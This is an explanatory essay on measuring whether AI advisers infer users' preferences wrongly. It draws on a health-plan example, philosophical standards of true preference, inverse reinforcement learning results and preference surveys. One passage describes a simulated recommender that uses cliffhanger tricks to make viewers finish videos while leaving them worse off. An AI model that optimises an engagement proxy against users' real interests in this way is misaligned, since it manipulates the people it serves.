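# How to Tell Whether an AI System Inferred a User's Preference Wrongly When the True Preference Cannot Be Observed

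## What counts as inferring a preference wrongly

AI systems that advise people or decide for them have to guess what those people want. An assistant that recommends a health plan has to guess how much its user minds a large unexpected bill. A hospital tool for unconscious patients has to guess which treatment the patient would choose. An inferred preference is what the system concludes the user wants. If that conclusion differs from the user's own preference, the system has made a misinference.

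Wrongly inferred preferences are harder to count than most kinds of AI error because nobody can observe a preference directly. An evaluator has to rely on signs such as choices, answers to questions and later regrets, any of which can mislead. Philosophers and economists also disagree about whether a good guess should match the preference a person acts on today, the one they would have with better information, or something else. An error rate means little until the evaluator has decided which preference the guess should match.

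### How a system infers a preference

Some of the better-described designs for inferring preferences come from medicine. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) traces several generations of "patient preference predictors", tools meant for patients who can no longer decide for themselves. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed surveying large numbers of people about their circumstances, their values and the treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios. A statistical model would then use an incapacitated patient's characteristics, such as age, education and religion, to estimate the probability that the patient wants a given treatment. Lamanna and Byrne suggested an "autonomy algorithm" that would mine health records and social media activity, including the posts a patient had liked. Earp and colleagues would fine-tune a large language model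 on the patient's own emails, posts and records, so that a clinician could ask it about the patient's wishes.

The reasoning is much the same in all of these. The designers start with a range of preferences the user might have and assume some link between preferences and evidence, for example that people who fear large bills tend to keep savings. The system picks the preference that best explains its evidence, then combines it with facts about the options to produce a recommendation. The assumed link is the weak point, and more evidence of the same kind does not test it, because very different preferences can fit the same behaviour under different assumptions about how people choose.

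To score the guesses, a developer needs a ground truth, the correct answer to compare each guess with. A biopsy can supply one for a model that reads X-rays, but preferences have no equivalent test. Agreement with the user's past choices proves little, because those choices already went into the inference. The user's answer to a direct question is one more piece of behaviour, which wording and mood can influence. Funer and Hempeler list validation among the unresolved problems of patient preference predictors. The measures they mention, such as a fall in the number of decisions people regret, are proxy measures, observable things that an evaluator uses in place of the preference itself.

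### The health-plan example

Suppose an assistant recommends one of two health plans to each of 1,000 users. The cheap plan costs $2,400 a year and has a $6,000 deductible, so the user pays the first $6,000 of the year's medical bills and the insurer pays the rest. The expensive plan costs $5,400 a year and has a $1,000 deductible. A user with no medical bills that year spends $3,000 less on the cheap plan, while a user with bills of $6,000 or more spends $2,000 more on it. The total cost is the same under both plans when bills come to $4,000.

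Which plan is better depends on how the user weighs a probable saving against a less probable large bill. The assistant tries to infer this from a short conversation and some spending records.

Suppose the assistant misread 200 of the 1,000, taking some cautious people for thrifty ones and some thrifty people for cautious ones. The evaluator does not know how many people were misread or which ones. We assume the figure only to work out how well a check performs.

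Say the evaluator writes to all 1,000 users a few weeks later, asks whether they would take the same plan again, and flags everyone who answers no. Suppose this flags 140 of the 200 users whom the assistant misread and 80 of the 800 whom it read correctly. The check's sensitivity is the share of misinferences it flags, which is 140 out of 200, or 70%. Its specificity is the share of correct inferences it leaves unflagged, which is 720 out of 800, or 90%.

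What the evaluator sees is 220 flags. That looks like an error rate of 22%, pleasantly close to the true 20%, but the closeness is luck. The check missed 60 misinferences and raised 80 false alarms, and the two mistakes nearly cancelled. Only 64% of the flagged users were in fact misread. A better assistant could have produced the same total. If it had misread only 100 people, and the check had a sensitivity and a specificity of 85% each, there would have been 85 true flags and 135 false ones, which is 220 again. In general,

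flags = sensitivity × misinferences + (1 − specificity) × correct inferences,

and the evaluator knows the left-hand side and the total number of users. The sensitivity, the specificity and the number of misinferences are all unknown.

### Bad outcomes and bad facts

Whether an assistant inferred a preference correctly does not depend on how its recommendation turns out. One user prefers low premiums and accepts the risk that comes with them. The assistant recommends the cheap plan, and she breaks a leg and owes $6,000. The assistant still inferred her preference correctly. Another user dreads large bills, but the assistant assumes he wants the lowest premium and puts him on the same plan. He has a healthy year, saves $3,000 and never complains. The assistant inferred his preference wrongly, but a check based on outcomes will probably miss the error.

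A user's factual mistake is different from a system's mistake about what the user wants. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* describes Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he believes it is the best treatment, when medicine A is. A system that records "Ron prefers B" has identified his request correctly, but one that records "Ron wants to recover and believes B will do it" has also identified the reason for the request, and can correct the belief. Ron is wrong about which medicine works best, and it would be odd to blame that on a misreading of what he wants.

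The assistant can also be wrong about the facts. Suppose it correctly infers that a user wants her asthma drugs covered from January, but wrongly tells her that the cheap plan pays for them before she has met the deductible. A better database of plans would fix that error. A factual error can also cancel out a mistake about the user's preference. An assistant that mistakes a cautious user for a thrifty one, and also overstates the price of the cheap plan, may recommend the expensive plan, which is the one the cautious user wanted. An evaluator should therefore score the inferred preference as well as the recommendation, which is possible only if the system records the two separately.

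It also helps to specify what the preference is about. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research from psychology and economics and concludes that people hold preferences in layers: immediate wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Someone can want the lowest possible payment this month, aim to keep her savings intact, and think of herself as a person who never leaves a debt to her family. A system may be right about the monthly payment and wrong about the savings. In the health-plan example, only the user's preference about the trade-off between premium and risk counts.

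### Misread, changed, or never settled

When an evaluator goes back to a user, her answer may disagree with what the assistant inferred. This can happen in at least three ways, and only one is plainly the assistant's error.

The user may have had a settled preference, one she would have expressed last week and in any reasonable wording, and the assistant inferred it wrongly.

Or her preference may have changed. In January she wanted the cheap plan, in May she learned that she was pregnant, and by June she wants the dear one. The January inference was correct in January. An evaluator who asks in June and counts the disagreement as a misinference has recorded an error that did not occur. Kanwal and Tran collect a good deal of evidence that preferences move in this way, across stages of life but also over hours, since hunger and arousal change how patient people are and how they judge risk.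 They also cite findings that choosing an option makes people like it more, especially where the initial preference was weak. That effect works in the assistant's favour: a misread user may come round to the plan she was wrongly steered into, and the evidence of the misreading goes with it. (The system itself may cause some of the change, which raises questions of its own.)

Finally, she may have had no settled preference to infer. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) opens with an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug and then said at which prices they would sell it back. Both groups could end up with the same things, yet the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. It would be hard to defend the difference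 as reasonable, but as Infante and colleagues point out, this does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. They also describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which workers picked a snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked more unhealthy snacks than those who chose after lunch, even for delivery at the same hour.

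A user may have no single preference between health plans. She might pick the cheap plan when the web page shows monthly premiums and the expensive one when it shows the cost of a bad year. If an assistant attributes a single preference to her, its error, if any, is overconfidence, because she has no such preference to misread. The correct inference would have been "no clear preference", but an evaluator who can only mark inferences right or wrong has no way to record that the user lacks one.

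Nobody knows how users of a typical assistant divide among these possibilities. The experiments probably exaggerate the share of people with unsettled preferences, since researchers who want to demonstrate a framing effect pick choices where they expect one. But buying insurance is a rare and confusing decision, so people probably lack a ready answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all 1,000 users in the example have settled preferences that last the whole year.

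### Four standards

Even a settled preference can have several versions. A person may want one plan today, prefer another once someone has explained it properly, and feel differently about both by December. The standard is the version an evaluator checks an inference against, and four candidates for it have serious defenders.

The simplest standard is present choice, which says the right answer is whatever the user picks, or would pick, now. Most of economics has traditionally used this standard. Its great advantage is that an evaluator can observe choices, and it also protects the user from advisers who think they know better. Its weakness is that it counts a choice as right even when the user is mistaken, as Ron is when he chooses the wrong medicine.

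The informed-preference standard deals with Ron's case. Harsanyi defines a person's informed preferences as those they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. He calls an actual preference that conflicts with these mistaken. He also wants the preference to be genuine, so he excludes compulsions, such as a neurotic's constant hand-washing, and tastes that people have talked themselves into because they are fashionable. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton defended related views. Brandt required only the information available at the time. Railton's version is structured like advice. Something is good for a person if a fully rational and fully informed version of that person would want the actual, less informed one to desire it, as stated in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025).

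In the insurance case, it matters how much information we assume an informed user has. If "all relevant information" included next year's medical bills, then anyone who cared only about money would have an informed preference for the more expensive plan exactly when those bills were going to exceed $4,000. A system that inferred a preference for the cheaper plan would then be wrong whenever such a user happened to have large bills, and we couldn't distinguish a wrong inference from bad luck. Harsanyi avoids this problem by arguing that, because nobody can predict the future, reasonable expectations must consist of a list of likely scenarios with sensible probabilities. On this reading, an informed user knows the terms of both plans and the odds of a large bill, but not whether the bill will come. Harsanyi openly admits the standard's drawback, which is that informed preferences are "theoretical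 constructs" that neither observation nor introspection can reach directly.

By the standard of later reflective endorsement, a user's true preference is what they would stand by after thinking it over or living with the result. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who argued for "nudging" people towards better decisions, appeal to something like this standard when they say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". The statistician Leonard Savage described reflecting on his own preferences in this way. Offered $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing, he preferred the certain sum. Offered an 11% chance of $500,000 or a 10% chance of $2,500,000, he preferred the larger prize. Together these choices broke the axioms of his own theory of rational decision. He then redescribed both pairs of options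 as draws from the same hundred lottery tickets, saw that only eleven tickets made any difference, considered what he preferred for those eleven, and reversed his second choice. He felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they doubt that his reflections led to the uniquely correct answer. A different redescription might have moved him the other way. Another problem with later endorsement is that the user may have changed in the meantime, or may judge on a different inner scale.

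Under the wellbeing standard, which is the furthest from what the user says or does, the right plan is the one that makes the user's life go better. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that satisfying preferences, even informed and rational ones, does not constitute wellbeing, although preferences are often decent evidence of it. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that Harsanyi's reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences should have led him on to happiness. Harsanyi had resisted that step. He wrote that people want real success and real affection and would not settle for the illusion of them, and that parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, rather than themselves.

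Anyone who accepts the wellbeing standard must still say what wellbeing is. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) lists the three accounts that philosophers usually recognise (pleasure, satisfied desires, and a list of objective goods) and argues that life satisfaction, which social scientists favour, is a form of the desire account. The economist Bernheim finds serious conceptual difficulties in attempts to measure wellbeing directly. A simpler problem with using this standard to evaluate an assistant is that a system could understand perfectly what its user wants and still fail, because what she wants is bad for her. That may be a grave fault in an adviser, but it is a stretch to call it misinference.

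### Objections to the informed standard

Informed preference is the obvious choice for many evaluators, but Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called it unworkable. He rejected the idea that one well-informed judge could rank the different lives a person might lead. Gwern's forum post *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs the argument. A judge who has not lived the lives may lack knowledge that only experience gives. If the judge lives them one after another, memories of the earlier lives keep the judge from experiencing the later ones as the person would. Wiping the judge's memory after each life avoids this, but the judge then forms each verdict in ignorance of the others, and the verdicts may conflict. Gwern replies that the argument assumes an infallible judge, and that a merely good one can work with incomplete knowledge and the occasional contradiction. One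 reader of the post added that some pairs of lives may not be comparable, and that it is acceptable for a theory to leave them unranked.

Connie Rosati raised a different objection in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarizes. She argued that what is good for a person must connect with something that person cares about, and a fully informed adviser might care about other things. For example, the adviser needs empathy to grasp how a person's blunt remarks hurt her friends. If the person has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may move her no more than a chocolate lover's recommendation moves someone who hates chocolate. Rosati also doubted that the idea of such an adviser is coherent. Unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity means choosing which sensibilities to have. An adviser who could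 fully appreciate both lives would adapt too readily to each to prefer either.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that a fully informed adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only to *full* information, and that she might well accept a standard on which being "informed" means knowing what one is capable of knowing. For most evaluators, this concession matters more than her objections, because a person can compare two insurance deductibles by knowing the terms and the odds, without having lived with each. The objections matter again when a decision would change the person making it, as with a move into residential care or a treatment that alters personality. In those cases, what the user would prefer if informed is a much less secure standard for judging the system's advice.

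David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who grounds a person's good in their desires should want to improve those desires first. Cleaning a watch can make it more accurate because the time does not depend on the watch. But if a person's desire is what makes an option good for her, an improved desire seems to have nothing to be more accurate about. Enoch suspected that defenders of the theory added the improvements to get answers they already liked. Sobel, who had criticised such theories in 1994, defended the improvements in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). He argues that information gives people a truer idea of what they are choosing, much as cleaning the palate between flavours of ice cream helps a taster. That seems right for health plans, where a user who misunderstands the word "deductible" is not really expressing a view about the plan. Enoch's suspicion still matters when reading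 an evaluation, because whoever decides how much information "informed" includes can change the error rate.

### Is there an inner preference to find?

Economists have had a parallel argument. After experiments showed that framing changes people's choices, many behavioural economists began to treat these changes as mistakes and to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues follow Hausman in calling this preference purification. They find it in the work of Thaler and Sunstein, of Hausman, and of Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker propose using a formula from decision theory to correct a patient's inconsistent survey answers, so that a doctor can act on the corrected answers when the patient is unconscious. An AI system does something similar when it fits a consistent preference model to inconsistent behaviour.

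Infante and colleagues think that trying to find a person's true preference by removing their errors presupposes a perfectly consistent agent inside each of us, whose choices are distorted by faulty psychology. To show that no such agent need exist, they imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who is Joe with unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows everything about how fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this may not be enough for him to rank them. If it isn't, he makes no error in reasoning by taking whichever is in front, just as Joe does. So one could remove every error from Joe's thinking and still find no underlying preference. They allow that some cases are easier, such as when energy suppliers sell an identical product at different prices.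 A customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake by any sensible account, because price ranks the tariffs independently of what anyone thinks, whereas nothing ranks cake and fruit in that way.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, expressly decline to posit any underlying preference, although Infante and colleagues describe their approach as similar to purification. Bernheim and Rangel separate the things a person chooses among from "ancillary conditions", such as the order of presentation, the default option or the time of day, which may affect the choice but which an outside planner treats as irrelevant. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if she never picks *y* when *x* is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. Where her choices conflict, the planner leaves the two options unranked.

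An evaluator could nearly carry out this test with the health plans. The evaluator would show a user the two plans with the premium first, with the deductible first, with costs by the month, and with costs by the year. If she chooses the cheap plan every time, an assistant that inferred a preference for the expensive one was wrong. If her choice changes with the layout, the evaluator can't tell whether the inference was wrong without good grounds for discarding one of the layouts, for instance because it hid the deductible in small print. Infante and colleagues regard discarding layouts as purification, and it requires a judgement that can't be based on the choices alone. However, this is a far smaller assumption than a complete set of hidden preferences.

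Sugden has stood by the charge, but others dispute it. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers his criticisms, and *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives them. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification itself, arguing that it can be based on what it takes for a person's attitudes to be consistent with each other, without assuming a reasoner inside the head.

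An evaluator can proceed before this dispute is settled. Infante and colleagues offer a modest alternative that they call regularisation. A doctor who must act may fit a consistent model to a patient's conflicting answers, as long as nobody claims that the patient held those consistent preferences all along. An evaluator may do the same with users who switch between plans. The "error rate" for these users then measures how far the assistant departs from the evaluator's own convention, so it should be reported separately from errors about users who did have a settled view.

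### One recommendation under four standards

One of the 1,000 users is a freelance designer with little money saved. The assistant concludes that she cares more about a low premium than about protection, and it recommends the cheap plan.

| Standard | The right plan for her, and why | The assistant's inference |
|---|---|---|
| Present choice | Cheap. She picks it herself, in the belief that the deductible applies only to hospital stays. | Right |
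| Informed preference | Dear. With the terms and the odds in front of her, she would pay to avoid a bill she cannot meet. | Wrong |
| Later endorsement | Cheap. After a healthy year she has $3,000 more than she would have had, and is glad of it. | Right |
| Wellbeing | Dear. Worry about bills kept her away from the doctor and soured much of the year. | Wrong |

The choice of standard also changes the total number of errors. Suppose the assistant misinfers the preferences of 200 of the 1,000 users by the informed standard, and 120 of those 200, like the designer, misunderstand the plans and would themselves pick the one it wrongly recommended. By the standard of present choice, those 120 inferences are correct. Suppose also that 30 of the other 800 users misunderstand the plans and would pick the one the assistant advised against. By the standard of present choice, those 30 inferences are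 errors. The total is now 80 plus 30, or 110, so the error rate falls from 20% to 11% even though the assistant and its recommendations haven't changed.

A company could publish either figure in good faith. The evaluator therefore has to write down the standard, including how much the "informed" user knows and on what date, before anyone computes a rate. For the health-plan example, we can use the informed preference on the day of the choice, when the user knows the terms of both plans and the odds of a large bill but not the coming year's bills. By that standard, the assistant misread 200 people's preferences.

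## Why observing more choices does not settle it

Observing more of a user's choices corrects the errors that come from a small sample. Ten years of her insurance choices, for example, would be much better evidence of how she feels about large medical bills than one conversation and some spending records. But another problem would remain even if an evaluator knew what she would do in every situation she could face.

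### Many explanations for the same choices

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, try to infer what someone wants from what they do. They describe a person's behaviour as a policy, which gives the action she would take in each situation, and her preferences as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add a planner, which represents everything that turns her preferences into actions, including her knowledge, biases and habits. Applying a planner *p* to a reward function *R* produces a policy *π*, written *p*(*R*) = *π*, but an observer sees only the policy.

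Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so observing more choices would add nothing. They then ask which pairs of planner and reward could have produced that policy. Every reward function fits with at least one planner, the one that ignores the reward and produces this policy regardless. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

A user who picks the cheap health plan every year may be thrifty and good at getting what she wants. She may instead have no view about insurance and renew out of habit. Or she may want the protection of the expensive plan and reliably act against that wish. Armstrong and Mindermann construct a general version of each explanation. In the rational version, the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. In the habit version, the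 reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces her behaviour regardless of the reward. In the perverse version, the reward is the negative of the rational one, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. All three versions predict that she will pick the cheap plan every year.

An experiment such as cutting the price of the expensive plan until she switches would not separate these explanations. Switching at a particular price does not look like habit, but the habit explanation still fits if it includes a habit of switching at that price. The perverse explanation fits without any change, because reversing both her wants and the way she acts on them cancels out in every situation.

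People commonly act against their own preferences in particular cases, such as putting off seeing a dentist for a year while wanting to go, though hardly anyone would seriously believe that a person does so their whole life. An evaluator has to decide which of a user's choices go against the user's preferences, and cannot determine this from the choices alone.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

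When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that this rule does not eliminate the explanation that a person's choices come from a long list of habits, even though such a list looks complex.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). A planner and a reward that fit the user's behaviour can together compute that behaviour, so a program for the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The rational, habit and perverse versions are each a program for her behaviour plus a line or two, such as an instruction to pick the highest score. All three are therefore very close to that minimum and among the simplest explanations available.

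The true explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to record what she wants as well as how and how far she departs from it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of one person would have to include how strong this bias is in her and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. Slovic and Tversky tested people on the Allais paradox, the kind of gamble on which Savage reversed himself, and found that the participants disagreed about which answer was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

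Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of the case but do not prove it, and they label it a conjecture. The part they do prove requires a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, since a rigged language could make any explanation short. But even if the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity cannot separate the true explanation from the perverse one, on which the user wants the exact opposite. Turning one into the other takes only two minus signs, so the two are always about equally complex, even if the true one is very simple.

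### What varied choices show if the user is rational

Observing more choices helps much more if the evaluator assumes that the user is rational. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) imagine a learner who can place a person in any environment and watch her behave optimally there. Behaviour cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only in their units, like prices in dollars and cents, or by a constant added to every outcome, but the evaluator does not need to distinguish them. Other reward functions differ in substance but make the same actions optimal in the environments observed so far. Amin and Singh prove that a small number of well-chosen environments removes this ambiguity. However, no experiment can rule out that the person is indifferent to everything, because any behaviour would then be rational.

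With health plans, the evaluator could vary the price. Suppose that a year brings either no medical bills or bills of more than $6,000, and that the chance of a bad year is one in five. The evaluator cuts the price of the expensive plan until the user has no preference between the two, which happens when it costs $1,667 more than the cheap one. At that point the cheap plan saves her $1,667 in a good year and costs her $3,333 more in a bad one. Good years are four times as likely, so a dollar lost in a bad year must matter twice as much to her as a dollar saved in a good one (4 × $1,667 = 2 × $3,333). At the normal prices, the cheap plan saves $3,000 in a good year and costs $2,000 more in a bad one, so she would want the expensive plan only if a dollar lost in a bad year mattered more than six times as much. Because it matters only twice as much, the evaluator concludes that she prefers the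 cheap plan.

But suppose she thinks the chance of a bad year is one in twenty. She then believes good years are nineteen times as likely as bad ones, so the same switching price means that she gives a bad-year dollar 9.5 times the weight of a good-year dollar. If she knew the real odds, she would want the expensive plan. Her choices reveal only a combination of the odds she believes in and the weight she gives to losses. Observing her choices at more prices would measure that combination more exactly, but would not separate her belief from her preference.

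Economists have long faced the same difficulty. They often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true odds, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers instead assumed that servers want to win the game, which let them estimate what servers believed about their chances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions remain possible when we are uncertain about an agent's whole model of the world.

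A good fit to the data does not show that the inferred preference is correct. Rawat and Rust show that any behaviour can be fitted perfectly by setting the reward for each option to the logarithm of the probability that the person picks it. If the user picks the cheap plan nine years in ten, its score is log 0.9 and the other plan's is log 0.1. The standard model of choice converts these scores back into exactly 90% and 10%. The scores fit because they only restate what she did, and they may predict wrongly when her circumstances change.

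### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Nobody is perfectly rational, so many methods make a looser assumption, such as that people tend to choose the better option but make random mistakes. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied how close such an assumption has to be to the truth. A system can be badly wrong about how random a person's choices are and still rank her possible courses of action correctly. But if it is even slightly wrong about how much she discounts the future, or about which outcomes her actions lead to, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to resemble the true one.

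Suppose, for example, that the system assumes a user values next year's rewards at 90% of this year's. It could infer that she gets a bonus of 90 points for joining a plan and a penalty of 100 points a year later. At the assumed rate these cancel out, so including them does not affect how well the inferred reward fits her behaviour. If her real rate is 91%, they leave a net penalty of 1 point. The data do not limit the size of the bonus and penalty, so the system could just as well have inferred 90 million and 100 million. That would leave a net penalty of 1 million points, which would outweigh everything she cares about.

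No sensible developer would allow rewards like that, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these failures, as long as the true reward remains among those allowed. Their theorems are about what a method can guarantee, so they provide little information about the typical case. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studied the question empirically. According to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it found that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Biases can even make preferences easier to infer. In one of Chan, Critch and Dragan's examples, a rational person moves away from a hole whichever reward she prefers, while an over-optimistic person risks falling in to reach the reward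 she values more. An observer who knows that she is over-optimistic can therefore tell which reward that is.

Most methods also assume that people discount the future at a constant rate. Psychologists have found that a hyperbolic curve, steep at first and flatter later, fits people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym. Joining is worth −1 point, exercising −16, and the benefits that follow 30. Anything one step away counts for half its value, and anything two steps away for a third. Before joining, a person values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so joining seems worthwhile. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and she would rather go home.

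Someone who doesn't foresee that they will skip the gym buys a membership and never uses it. Someone who does foresee it never joins, so their choices look the same as those of a person who doesn't want to get fit. Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited data on such people is generally not enough to work out what would be best for them at a steady discount rate. The same problem arises with an insurance customer who picks the low premium every January, always meaning to start saving for medical bills in February.

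### Which assumptions would be enough

People infer what others want every day, even when their choices suggest otherwise. We can often tell that a friend wants to stop smoking even as he lights a cigarette. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what mistakes they make. They call these normative assumptions because they include a view of what counts as reasonable behaviour.

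Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, suggest where such assumptions come from. Some are so obvious that people rarely state them, for example that a man who is red in the face and shouting insults is angry, and that his anger is not a good thing. Others concern which of a person's conflicting preferences should take priority, for example moral values over matters of taste. Programmers also add assumptions without noticing when they correct an "obvious" error or label data. Gorman and Armstrong think a full list would be far too complex to write by hand.

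Judging insurance choices does not require a full list, and fairly weak assumptions can rule out a lot. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best available. Each limit excludes some possible rewards, and observing another person can only exclude more. For the user with the cheap plan, a tight enough limit would rule out the perverse explanation, because someone who always picks the plan she likes less falls far short of the best available. It would not rule out indifference, and Kim and colleagues need further conditions for that.

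The limit has to come from outside the data, and if it is too strict it will exclude the true reward. The method also assumes that everyone observed is pursuing the same reward. Several people demonstrating one task to a robot may be, but 1,000 insurance customers are not. An evaluator would have to apply the method to choices one user made on many occasions.

Economists often rely on knowing the value of just one option. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction, in which the researchers set the value of quitting at zero and used that to infer the other values. If the assumed value is wrong, the model can fit the observed choices perfectly and still give the wrong preferences.

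Methods of this kind have worked in practice. Rawat and Rust report that researchers at Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. They also cite Todd and Wolpin, who fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour. Such results are good evidence that a model captures how people behave, but weaker evidence about what people want, because a different combination of planner and reward could have produced the same predictions.

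Gorman and Armstrong simulated viewers who respond both to what they enjoy in a video and to tricks such as cliffhangers. With a recommender that knew both and aimed only to get videos watched to the end, viewers finished about 77% of videos. With one that always chose the video the viewer would enjoy most, they finished about 46%. Yet the value to viewers was around +3 with the second recommender and −2.4 with the first, where zero is the value of doing something else. An evaluator who assumed that people finish the videos they want to watch would have ranked the recommenders in the wrong order. Gorman and Armstrong chose the strength of the tricks themselves, so the simulation doesn't show how often this happens with real viewers.

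Other kinds of evidence can sometimes help when observing more choices cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her hand probably wins. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that his hand is better. Someone who could inspect her reasoning could tell which explanation was right, but only if they knew what each step represented. That is hard to work out for a computer program and much harder for a brain.

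### Stating the assumption

Every measure of misinference therefore depends on an assumption about how people err, even if the evaluator has not noticed it. For example, asking users in the follow-up letter whether they would take the same health plan again works only if the users whom the assistant misread tend to realise that something is wrong.

Once the evaluator has written the assumption down, they can vary it and see whether the conclusion changes. For the user who switches plans at a price difference of $1,667, the important assumption is about how likely she thinks a bad year is.

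| Her estimate of the chance of a bad year | Weight she gives a bad-year dollar | Plan she would want at normal prices if she knew the true chance was 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | Cheap |
| 10% | 4.5 | Cheap |
| 5% | 9.5 | Expensive |

If the assistant inferred that she would prefer the cheap plan once informed, it was right if her estimate is above about 8% and wrong if it is below. Reporting this threshold lets readers judge whether users are likely to be optimistic enough to fall below it. Evaluators who simply count the inference as correct are assuming that users are not that optimistic.

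## Asking the user again

In the last example, the evaluator lacked one number, the user's own estimate of her chance of a bad year. The evaluator could not infer it from her choices but can ask her for it. The evaluator can also ask which plan she wants and compare her answer with what the assistant inferred. Her answer may be wrong, because people misread questions, forget what they wanted and agree out of politeness. But asking lets the evaluator decide what she knows when she answers, and ask the same question twice.

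### Writing the question

Under the present-choice standard, the evaluator can simply ask which plan the user wants, but under the informed standard, the evaluator has to include the relevant information in the question. For the health plans, the evaluator could tell each user that the cheap plan costs $3,000 less a year, but that about one person in five in her position has bills of more than $6,000 and ends up paying $2,000 more on that plan. The evaluator would then ask which plan she would have wanted on the day she signed up, had she known this.

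If the evaluator left out the information and asked only "Which plan do you want?", and everyone answered perfectly, the answers would measure present choice. The measured error rate would be 11% instead of 20%, because many of the misread users misunderstand the plans and would pick the one the assistant wrongly recommended.

A comprehension question can help show whether the user understood the explanation. The evaluator might ask who would pay a $5,000 hospital bill under the cheap plan if it were her first bill of the year. If she thinks the insurer would pay, her choice of plan is not informed. The evaluator should also offer "no clear preference" as an answer and separately report the users who choose it.

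Ideally, the evaluator should ask before the user has seen any recommendation, and keep the answer from the assistant. If the user has already seen the recommendation, the evaluator should at least ask before a large bill or a healthy year gives the user a reason to judge the plan by its outcome. The evaluator should ask a random sample of everyone the assistant advised, including people who have since left, because those who complained and those who stayed are not typical in how well the assistant inferred their preferences.

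### A survey inside a video feed

In January 2026, Meta described a daily survey in Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos. In a random share of viewing sessions, Meta asks one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", which viewers answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta collects thousands of responses a day and weights them to correct for how it sampled people and for who didn't respond.

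The company used these answers to score its older rules of thumb for guessing what interests a viewer. It then reduced the answers to two categories and trained a new model to predict them. Precision, the share of predicted matches that viewers confirmed, rose from 48.3% with the rules to 63.2% with the new model. Recall, the share of viewers' reported matches that the system found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

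Together, these figures imply that viewers reported a match about 39% of the time. A rule that never predicted a match would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. The old rules were only a little better than chance at picking out matches, since picking videos at random would have given a precision of 39%.

Both precision figures treat the survey answer as the truth. If a viewer hits the wrong number, or rates a video lower because she is tired, the mismatch counts as the model's error. Because the new model is trained on survey answers too, it has an advantage even if it infers viewers' preferences no more accurately. If viewers exaggerate their interest in documentaries, a model that learns to predict the exaggeration will score well.

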